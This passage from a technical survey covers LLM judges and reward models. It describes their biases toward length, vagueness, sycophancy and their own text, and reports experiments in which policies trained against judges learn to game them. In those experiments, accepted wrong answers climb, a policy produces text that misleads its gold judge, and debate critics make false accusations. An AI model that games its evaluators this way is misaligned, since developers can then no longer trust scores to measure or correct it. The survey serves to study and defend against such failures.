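This win rate is on the correct side of 50 percent but too close to it. Comparing two such win rates can still mislead, because presentation order may decide more pairs for one policy than for the other. When Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions, order decided 72 percent of the items with its own text and 26 percent of those with other models' text. Its own text therefore seemed to do 19.5 percentage points worse than the others, but it did 1.9 points better on items where the verdict was the same in both orders.

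Swapping the order of the two responses does not correct a length bias that the judge shares with the reward model, because the judge tends to favor the longer response in either position.

### Changing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared how reward models, prompted judges and people react to five features of responses: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A vague response here is one that touches on many points without saying anything specific about them.

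Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o wrote a response, rewrote it to add more of the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that both would contain the side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and their developers had trained them all on Skywork, a collection of 80,000 preference pairs. The prompted judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

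People preferred the longer version in 33.7 percent of pairs, while the reward models preferred it in 60.1 percent. For jargon, the figures were 20.9 and 47.5 percent. The reward models also chose the vague version about 61 percent of the time, much more often than people did. They chose lists 89.5 percent of the time, but people liked lists about as much. The reward models chose the more sycophantic version no more often than people, who chose it about half the time.

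The prompted judges were also biased towards length and vagueness, the two features on which they disagreed with people most. They were worse than the reward models on sycophancy, choosing the more agreeable version roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time. If a policy changed only by becoming more agreeable, these judges would give it a win rate of about 80 percent, while people would be evenly split.

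Sycophancy is therefore a bias of the judges but not of these reward models. The judges can still miss a failure if the policy becomes sycophantic for another reason, such as the thumbs-up signal that OpenAI added before the GPT-4o update. Length and vagueness are more worrying in ordinary RLHF because both the reward model and the judge favour them.

Similar overall rates can also hide disagreement about individual responses. People and the reward models favored sycophancy about equally often, yet they disagreed on 40.6 percent of the pairs. Such disagreements can cancel out in a win rate, but they lead to poor choices in best-of-n sampling.

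The samples were small, with around 90 usable pairs per feature, but the gaps between people and reward models on length and jargon are about 26 points each, too large to be due to chance. The human standard was also imperfect. The researchers judged the vague pairs themselves because most of those questions were about research on language processing. All the questions were in English, and each conversation had only one turn.

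### How far the training data explains the bias

To find where the reward models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. When only one response in a pair used a list, that response was labelled the better one 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. The researchers argue that reward models turn such small imbalances into strong preferences.

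This explanation fits jargon well but length poorly. In the altered pairs, length correlated at −0.09 with people's choices and 0.67 with the reward models' choices. Length had about the same correlation with the labels in the training sample as with people's choices, so those labels did not generally favour longer responses. The reward models' preference for length may instead come from a minority of easy examples, as Singhal and colleagues suspected, or from the language models they were built on.

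The study did not trace the judges' biases to any data. Developers also train commercial language models on preferences, so the judges plausibly acquired their biases through a similar process. If so, a judge that has never seen a particular preference dataset may still have learned the same bias from another one.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to reduce the reward models' biases by training them on extra pairs in which the rejected response contained more of the unwanted feature. Training on pairs that targeted length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the models' preference for longer responses from 60.1 to 45.2 percent and for jargon from 47.5 to about 23 percent. Accuracy on RewardBench fell by only about 0.9 percent. They didn't train policies with the resulting models, so the result doesn't rule out one bias replacing another.

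### Twelve judge biases

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates biases from ordinary errors. A judge makes an error when it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to see which response is better, for example if it accepts 7 as the square root of 36. It has a bias if something irrelevant changes its verdict while the responses' quality stays the same. A more capable judge should make fewer errors, but it won't necessarily be less biased.

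Their taxonomy has twelve biases in four groups:

- Superficial quality: length, citations of authorities, attractive formatting, assertive tone, sycophancy, emotional tone and concrete detail.
- Context: a claim that most people prefer one response, or a phrase such as "wait, let me think" between the two responses, which makes the later one look like a correction.
- Presentation: position.
- Diversity: statements of the writer's gender or race.

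The context and presentation biases don't apply to a reward model that scores one response at a time, so a policy can't have learned to exploit them through that model's scores. The other nine biases can affect both this kind of reward model and a judge.

To measure the superficial biases, Zhou and colleagues started from response pairs with human labels. They had a language model weaken the feature in the better response and strengthen it in the worse one. For position, they moved the better response from first to second. The table shows how often evaluators that had chosen correctly before a change chose wrongly after it.

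| Evaluator | Type | Length | Formatting | Assertive tone | Sycophancy | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 8.1% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| o4-mini | Prompted | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 26.9% | 45.8% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | Reward model | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 13.7% | – |
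| Skywork-Llama-8B, older version | Reward model | 22.2% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 13.6% | – |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that general-purpose prompted models resist these cues better than specialised judges do. Their results support this for the older reward models but only partly for the newest. Averaged over the nine biases that apply to both kinds of evaluator, the rate was 9 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 12 percent for the newer Skywork model and 15 percent for o4-mini. Attractive formatting misled Claude and the newer Skywork model about equally often. A prompted judge is therefore not necessarily less biased than a good reward model.

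These rates may be too low. Zhou and colleagues discarded altered pairs when Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer preferred the originally better response, which removed 209 of the 500 length pairs. Some of those rewrites had probably changed the quality, but Gemini may have misjudged others. The rates would then understate any bias that Gemini shares with the other judges.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all had strong biases towards lists, bold text, links and emojis. Because judges and people can share these biases, their agreement in favour of responses with such features does not show that the policy has improved.

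### Why a correlation can miss a length bias

These results seem to conflict with Norman and colleagues' audit of 21 judges, which found a correlation between length and verdict below 0.011 for every judge. But a correlation can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality, which a controlled alteration is meant to do.

Suppose a judge's preference depends on

quality difference + 0.3 × length difference,

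with both differences measured in standard deviations. If longer responses in the collection tend to be slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.3 between length and quality, the two effects cancel and length has no correlation with the judge's preference. Yet making a response one standard deviation longer still helps it as much as improving its quality by 0.3 standard deviations. A judge can also favour length on some tasks and penalise it on others, as several reward models do, and a correlation over all tasks will average the two.

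The audit's correlations are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 comparisons, even a judge with no length bias would typically show a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction by chance. This is a reason not to read much into the exact figures, though it doesn't prove there is a problem, because all 21 judges saw the same pairs.

The controlled alteration is more informative for judging an optimised policy, because training can add length without adding quality. But the model making the alteration, even when asked only to lengthen a response, may also add useful information or make the response clumsier.

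### Does a judge favour its own text?

A judge may also favour its own text or that of a related model, a bias called self-preference. As Żatuchin recounts, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that self-preference in summarisation was linked to models' ability to recognise their own summaries. That year, Wataoka and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that judges prefer familiar text. The judges gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, regardless of who wrote it.

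A third possibility is that the judge's own text is better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that earlier measurements could not rule this out, because they compared a judge's scores for its own responses with its scores for other models' responses. A judge that gives its own responses an 8 and other models' responses a 6 is not biased if its own deserve an 8. The paper instead compared the judge's score for its own response with a "gold" judgment of the same response. According to Żatuchin, it also found that rewriting both responses in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Żatuchin cites a 2025 study by a different group, which found that most of strong judges' self-preference on checkable tasks was deserved because their answers were correct.

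The evidence on familiarity is mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied judges that grade responses against written criteria. For the responses each judge found most predictable, it calculated a ratio that is above 1 if the judge favours its own. The ratio was 1.48 on coding tasks but only 1.03 on health questions, so familiarity may explain nearly all of the preference on health questions but not on coding tasks. On the coding tasks, the ratio rose to 1.88 for responses that the judges recognised as their own.

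Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having judges evaluate selections made by themselves or by other models. Each judge selected in a distinct pattern, so its own selections should have been the most familiar. But self-preference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. This is evidence against familiarity in general as the cause of self-preference, though familiarity with a writing style might still contribute.

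### A taste that models share

Żatuchin's analysis suggests that self-preference is the smaller problem. Each of the five models in the experiment judged text from all five, which makes it possible to split the share of choices that went to the model-written text into

average + effect of the writer + effect of the judge + γ,

where γ applies only when the writer and the judge are the same model. Over all three kinds of description, γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The experiment had a 97 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points. By contrast, every judge preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human-written ones, between 77 and 95 percent of the time, while people preferred them only 36 percent of the time.

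All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin owns a company with a commercial interest in whether AI models share one taste, though the analysis uses public data. Other studies Żatuchin cites found that judges favoured models from their own family by about 3 to 12 points, which is much less than the gap between these judges and people.

Choosing a judge from another company can therefore reduce self-preference without removing the bias toward model-written text. This bias matters most when the baseline is human writing, as it was when Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to compare policies' summaries with those in the Reddit dataset. When language models wrote both responses, much of the bias should cancel out, unless training has made one model's responses more typical of model writing than the other's.

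### When the judge helped to make the training data

A judge that helped produce a model's training data is not independent of that model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting bias. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write responses to 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

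Their leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60 percent and Gemini gives the same student 40 percent, the average is 50 percent and the score is (60 − 50)/50 = 20 percent. Li and colleagues average the scores of the two students being compared. The table shows their results for GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral-7B as the student.

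| Relation between the judge and the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the responses | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's responses wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but another series wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only labelled pairs of responses | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to RLHF with AI-generated labels. The students first learned from human-written data and then wrote two responses to each prompt. GPT-4o or Gemini chose the better one, and DPO trained the student on those choices. A score of 5.2 percent is equivalent to win rates of about 52.6 and 47.4 percent from the two judges, so the bias was small. A choice between two responses transfers much less of a model's style than a full response does.

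The bias could be larger in a system that optimises harder. Suppose GPT-4o labels the preference data, a reward model learns from the labels, and a policy trains against that reward model for thousands of steps. The reward model imitates GPT-4o's preferences, so if GPT-4o also judges the policy, it will tend to score highly whatever the policy has learned to overdo. Li and colleagues did not test this case, since they used related models only to write responses, not to label preference data.

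The judges' bias towards their own students didn't seem to come from recognising them. When asked to identify their own students' responses, the judges did no better than guessing. The responses still contained traces of the teacher, because a small classifier could tell which of the three teachers a student had learned from 82.4 percent of the time. Surface features accounted for a large part of the bias. In a separate test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting responses to remove their style reduced the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, and removing their formatting reduced it to 9.8 percent.

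A low leakage score doesn't prove that a judge is independent. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was −0.1 percent with one student model and 1.7 percent with the other. Neither judge may have been biased towards its own student, or their preferences may be so similar that each favours the other's student as much as its own. The score can't distinguish these explanations because it measures only differences between judges.

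### Judges that agree with one another

Researchers often check a judge by comparing it with judges from other companies. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) made this comparison in *Alignment Tampering*, which studies how RLHF can amplify an unwanted behavior. They trained a language model to give good answers that mentioned "AI" and poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the model's responses, and a reward model trained on those rankings learned to reward the word itself. After PPO, nearly every response contained "AI".

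GPT-4.1 didn't have this bias. When two responses were otherwise similar, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4 percent of the time. The trained policy's win rate still rose, because the answers that mentioned "AI" were also more helpful and less harmful. The win rate correctly reflected this improvement, but it didn't show that training had also made the policy mention "AI" more often.

To support their use of GPT-4.1, Hahm and colleagues selected cases in which it had ranked a response with "AI" first and one without it last. Gemini 3 Pro ordered the two responses the same way in 99.8 percent of these cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 99.4 percent. For the choice of winner in the win-rate comparisons, GPT-4.1 had a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 with a Gemini model and 0.71 with Claude Sonnet 4.

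The near-perfect figures come from the easiest cases, which compared responses the researchers had built to be good with responses they had built to be bad. Over the full rankings of four responses, the rank correlation between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro was 0.48, meaning they ordered about 74 percent of pairs the same way.

Agreement with people was more modest. Twenty participants picked the best and worst of four responses to each of about 1,000 prompts. GPT-4.1's top choice matched theirs 54 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random picks, and it ranked their best response above their worst 75 percent of the time. Only one person judged each prompt, so part of the disagreement is ordinary variation between people, and these figures are not directly comparable with the 99 percent. They do show that near-unanimity among judges on selected pairs is a poor guide to how often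 any of them would match a person's choice.

Close agreement between judges can be a sign of shared error. Suppose two judges each match people's choices on 70 percent of pairs and agree with each other on 90 percent. On the 10 percent where they disagree, exactly one of them matches people, and because they are equally accurate, each is right on half of those pairs. They are therefore both right on 65 percent of all pairs and both wrong on 25 percent. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only 9 percent and would agree on only 58 percent.

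## What happens when a model is optimised against the judge?

A judge is useful for evaluation only while no model is optimised against it. If developers use its verdicts as the training reward, the policy learns to exploit the judge's errors, just as it would exploit a reward model's. The problem is milder when developers use the verdicts to choose between prompts or checkpoints (saved versions of a policy), or when they prepare a model for a leaderboard that the judge scores.

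### Choosing by the judge's verdicts

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score tends to overstate its quality, even if the judge is unbiased. Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints on 200 prompts each, and every checkpoint has a true win rate of 50 percent. Each measured win rate has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten will average about 55 percent, and the reported gain will be entirely due to chance. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this effect in loops that repeatedly propose new candidates and keep those that score best on a fixed set of test items. After 19 rounds, the loops' own scores overstated the gain by an average of 10.8 points with 16 items, 6.1 with 64 and 1.8 with 256.

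More test items reduce this error, but they don't correct the judge's biases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that found keywords a judge was sensitive to, although nothing in its history pointed to them. Copying these keywords raised the score more easily than real precision did. Tuning the judge had a similar problem, because it fitted the judge to the ten tuning cases rather than to human judgment in general.

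Best-of-n selection can also exploit a judge. In Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. With one program per problem, the share of programs the judge accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed their tests. When the judge chose from 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed rose only from 27 to 29 percent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) also found that judges' scores were weak guides for selection on two datasets where a fixed formula could check each output.

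Selection by a judge can still find real improvements. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), prompts chosen with a Llama 3.3 judge still beat a rival method's prompts when judges from other model families re-scored the outputs. The new judges had reference answers, which probably made them harder to mislead.

### Training against a frozen judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured what happens when a zero-shot judge supplies the training reward. The policies were two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Wang first trained them on 2,000 worked solutions to GSM8K school mathematics problems, then with GRPO on 5,473 other problems. The judge's parameters were frozen. Its prompt contained the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and asked whether the solution's final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much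 more probable "Yes" was than "No" as the judge's response.

Wang used eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 combinations of judge and policy. The judge was larger than the policy in ten of these combinations. The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33 percent of 200 held-out problems before training.

| Judge | Accuracy after 150 steps | Answers accepted, before → after | Depth of exploitation |
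|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9% | 68% → 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 25% | 57% → 91% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% | 47% → 58% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11% | 60% → 91% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 60% → 88% | 67% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 2% | 62% → 100% | 99% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 21% | 59% → 94% | 85% |

The last column shows how much the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers rose during training, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge at first accepted about 27 percent of the policy's wrong answers. By steps 101 to 150 it accepted 86 percent, which is about four-fifths of the way from 27 to 100.

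With that judge, acceptance of the held-out answers rose from 57 to 91 percent while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. A developer who saw only the judge's verdicts would have concluded that the model had improved. Average accuracy rose by no more than 4 points in any of the 12 settings. Gains of a few points are hard to rule out, because accuracy on 200 problems has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

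To test whether the judges' rewards were the cause, Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. On 500 held-out problems, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95 percent interval 1.3 to 9.6). The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. The judges' rewards therefore caused the larger policy's earlier failure to improve, but the smaller policy may not have been able to learn much in such a short run. With the true-answer reward, the smaller policy scored 32 percent on the original 200 problems, so the weakest judges' rewards caused its falls to 9 and 2 percent.

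The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the solution. In a sample of 220 accepted answers that the automatic check had marked wrong, the first error was a faulty plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. The accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones in all but one setting, so padding doesn't explain why the judge accepted them.

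Accuracy during training could also have misled a developer. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the smaller policy's accuracy on its training samples rose from 24 to 39 percent. Wang found that the policy was mostly becoming less random. After 50 steps, accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 13 points for randomly sampled answers, but only 0.4 points when the policy always chose its most probable next token. Training with the true answers had a similar early effect.

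### Does a larger judge hold out better?

Within each model family, policies exploited larger judges less deeply. The evidence is strongest for Qwen, where the depth of exploitation fell from 98 to 82 to 37 percent as the judge grew. In the Llama and OLMo families, the smaller and larger judges came from different releases, so size may not explain all of the difference.

Across families, the judge's size predicted the depth of exploitation poorly. The depth was 37 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 67 percent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 85 percent for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. The judge's ability to separate right from wrong answers before training was a better predictor. This ability was measured as the chance that the judge scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one, and its rank correlation with the depth of exploitation was −0.69 (95 percent interval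 −0.94 to −0.14).

A larger judge can also accept errors that a policy learned by exploiting a smaller one. Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on its own verdicts about GSM8K answers. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge that was not used in the training came to accept 77 percent of the policy's wrong answers, up from 57 percent. Wang found weaker transfer between model families. A Llama judge accepted some of the wrong answers that the larger Qwen judges had accepted, but few of those that the smallest had.

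Wang's models are tiny by 2026 standards, and the results cover one task, one judge prompt and two to four runs per setting. Training used no KL penalty, and the judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning first. A judge that reasons might be harder to exploit.

### The judge's ability or its distance from the policy

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a language model supplies the reward. If exploitation depends on the gap between judge and policy, developers must keep improving the judge as their policies improve, but if it depends on the judge's own ability, a judge that resists one policy should also resist a stronger one.

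Kenton and colleagues trained a policy in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge's rewards kept rising after accuracy began to fall. They rose almost as much on held-out problems as on training problems, probably because a policy can exploit the same weaknesses in a judge on many questions. Testing on new prompts with the same judge would therefore not have revealed the problem.

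When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words, the policy exploited it faster. This fits both explanations, because weakening the judge reduces its ability and also widens the gap in ability between it and the policy.

Wang tried to separate the two by comparing settings in which they predict different results. In one, the judge had 6.3 times as many parameters as the policy (3 billion against 0.5 billion), and in the other 4.9 times as many (7 billion against 1.5 billion). The first judge also had the larger advantage by a measure of skill, so if the gap determined how long exploitation took, it should have taken at least as long with the first judge as with the second. But the depth of exploitation reached 50 percent after about 26 steps with the first judge and 90 with the second. Another pair of settings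 showed the same pattern, with 19 steps and 37 steps.

This is evidence against the gap explanation, but the statistics over all 12 settings can't clearly separate it from an explanation based on the judge's ability. Wang also didn't properly test a judge weaker than the policy, the case that most concerns Kenton and colleagues, because the one judge that was smaller than its policy solved the problems about equally well.

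*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from larger policies. The researchers trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions with the same weak judge. All three policies exploited the judge to about the same extent, even though the gap between policy and judge was presumably wider for the larger ones. Gao and colleagues found much the same with two sizes of policy and a trained reward model.

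The policy's own error rate limits how far a judge can overstate its accuracy. If a is the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)·f − a·m.

A judge can overstate a policy's accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou's 4-billion-parameter policy, held to a format that suppressed its reasoning, solved about 20 percent of problems both before and after training, while its own acceptance rate rose from 72 to 94 percent. After training, the judge therefore overstated accuracy by about 74 points, close to the maximum of about 80. With reasoning, the policy solved 84 percent of a related set of problems before training, and the overstatement after training was 9 points. Developers therefore face the greatest risk of overstated accuracy on tasks that their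 policies often get wrong.

### Adding a critic, or making the judge answer first

Kenton and colleagues tested debate as a remedy, with a critic helping the judge find errors. One model learns both roles, writing a solution as the generator and then arguing against it as the critic. The judge reads the solution and the critique, then votes eight times on whether the generator's answer is correct. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic's is 1 − r.

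Accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent with the judge alone, 74.7 percent with debate and 77.3 percent with true answers as the reward. Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45 percent

of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge. This figure is uncertain, partly because there was only one run with true answers. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, while it fell with the judge alone. A developer who has no correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training, so a method that doesn't require stopping at the right moment is valuable.

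Letting the generator reply to the critic further improved the weakened judge's accuracy, bringing it close to that of the standard judge with a single critique. The extra round made no difference with the standard judge.

The critic can also learn to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and won on almost every prompt, so Kenton and colleagues limited them to 50 to 150 words. They believe a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. Even with a limit, critics facing the weakened judge often made false accusations. They cite a parallel study by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved the generator's accuracy while the critic increasingly misled the judge.

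Training against a judge that compared two solutions side by side led to faster exploitation than training against one that gave separate verdicts, although such comparisons can improve a judge's choice between fixed responses. Debate did better, but the experiments covered only mathematics, where a critic can point to a definite mistake. Debate may work less well on questions of judgment or taste.

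Zhou's remedy is to make the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. A 4-billion-parameter judge accepted 71.9 percent of the trained policy's wrong answers when Zhou only told it to recompute the answer, but 1.2 percent when it had to write down its own answer first, with the policy's solution still in view. In another experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's solution, and its verdicts served as the training reward. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

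This method needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that it can match exactly. On coding problems, making the 1.7-billion-parameter judge commit to its own solution first made it easier to exploit, because most of its solutions were wrong. Zhou leaves open-ended writing, which has no single correct answer, to future work.

### Rubrics and reasoning judges on open-ended tasks

For open-ended tasks, developers often have a judge grade each response against a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues used this method to train 7-billion-parameter policies on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel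 members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21% throughout | 19% to 28% throughout |

A typical mistake was to give full credit for a criterion with two requirements when the response met only one. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weaker one made about seven times as many.

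A better judge can't correct a rubric that omits something important. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's responses to the original model's on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's responses on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, its ratings rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90 percent of the weight in the rubrics was for including something, so adding material could earn the policy a lot of reward even if it introduced errors. The panel may be biased about length, but its lower ratings for factual correctness suggest that style was not the only problem.

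One remedy that takes little extra compute is to vary which criteria count. *Rubric Dropout* ignored a random 30 to 50 percent of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that the policy could not rely on any one of them. With half the criteria dropped, the average score from a stronger judge late in training was about 7 points higher on science questions and 2 points higher on medical ones, though the science score still fell by 16 points from its peak. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge to study how policies come to exploit them.

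Reasoning judges seem at first to solve the problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, so the Qwen3 judges were not zero-shot. Policies trained with judges that scored responses without reasoning first all ended with low gold scores. A larger non-reasoning judge delayed the decline but did not prevent it, even when given rubrics. With reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising.

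But when the researchers read 100 responses from one of the most successful policies, they found that it had learned to consistently produce text that misled the gold judge about the quality of the response. Changing the judge's prompt didn't stop this. Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses didn't predict this. It was almost the same for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge (0.89) as for a 14-billion-parameter judge that used rubrics without reasoning (0.90), although the policies trained against them received very different gold scores.

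The deception also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time, which ranked the policy, built on Llama 3.1 8B, above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. Liu and colleagues had not trained the policy against GPT-4.1, so a developer who tuned a model on the benchmark's verdicts might find the judge's errors even more easily. People can also attack judges deliberately, with text meant to win a good verdict regardless of the text's quality.

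## How can a judged win rate be checked and corrected?

Suppose a judge prefers a trained policy's response to the baseline's on 60 percent of prompts. To estimate how often people would prefer the policy's response, a developer needs to know the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the judge's accuracy on pairs where people prefer the policy's response, and specificity is its accuracy on pairs where they prefer the baseline's.

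### What a 60 percent win rate can mean

The judge reports a win when it recognises a true win or mistakes a true loss for one. The observed rate is therefore

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity),

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to prompted judges. An observed rate of 60 percent can correspond to very different true rates:

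| Sensitivity | Specificity | True win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 33% |

In the second row, the policy truly wins on 667 of 1,000 prompts. The judge labels 533 of those wins correctly and mislabels 67 of the 333 losses as wins, for a total of 600, so it understates the improvement. In the third row, the policy truly wins on only 500 prompts, which is no improvement. The judge still counts 600 wins, 400 of them true and 200 false.

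Optimisation can easily lower the judge's specificity. If a policy has learned to overuse a feature that biases the judge in its favour, its losing responses have that feature too, so the judge wrongly labels more of them as wins. In an extreme case from Wang's experiment, where the judge also supplied the training reward, specificity fell from 0.73 to 0.14.

Outdated error rates can make the corrected win rate less accurate than the raw one. A developer who measured 0.8 and 0.8 on the starting model's responses would estimate the true win rate of the policy in the third row at 67 percent, which is further from 50 than the raw figure. The human-labelled sample must therefore come from the trained policy's outputs, as must the sample used to test a repaired reward model.

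*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much a judge's error rates can differ between models. Mistral Large was one of two judges that marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to exam questions as right or wrong. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened this gap to 33.0 points (95 percent interval 19.4 to 49.3). Mistral Large was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where a sum of 1 means that the verdicts carry no information.

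A judge's error rate can also change with the length of the text. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four strong judges on six datasets and found that accuracy generally fell with length on three of them, with no common pattern on the other three. An error rate estimated from labels on short responses may therefore not hold for a policy that has learned to write long ones.

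### How many human labels it takes

The correction also widens the margin of error, because the developer has to estimate the judge's error rates from a limited number of human labels. Let p be the observed rate, θ the corrected one, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. With n verdicts, m₁ labelled true wins and m₀ labelled true losses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

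With 1,000 verdicts, the raw win rate of 60 percent has a 95 percent margin of about 3 points. Suppose people also label 200 random pairs, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8. The corrected rate is then 67 percent, with a margin of about 10 points. If specificity is 0.6 instead, the corrected rate is 50 percent, with a margin of about 17 points. Collecting more verdicts reduces the sampling error in the raw rate, but not the error in estimating sensitivity and specificity from the 200 labeled pairs.

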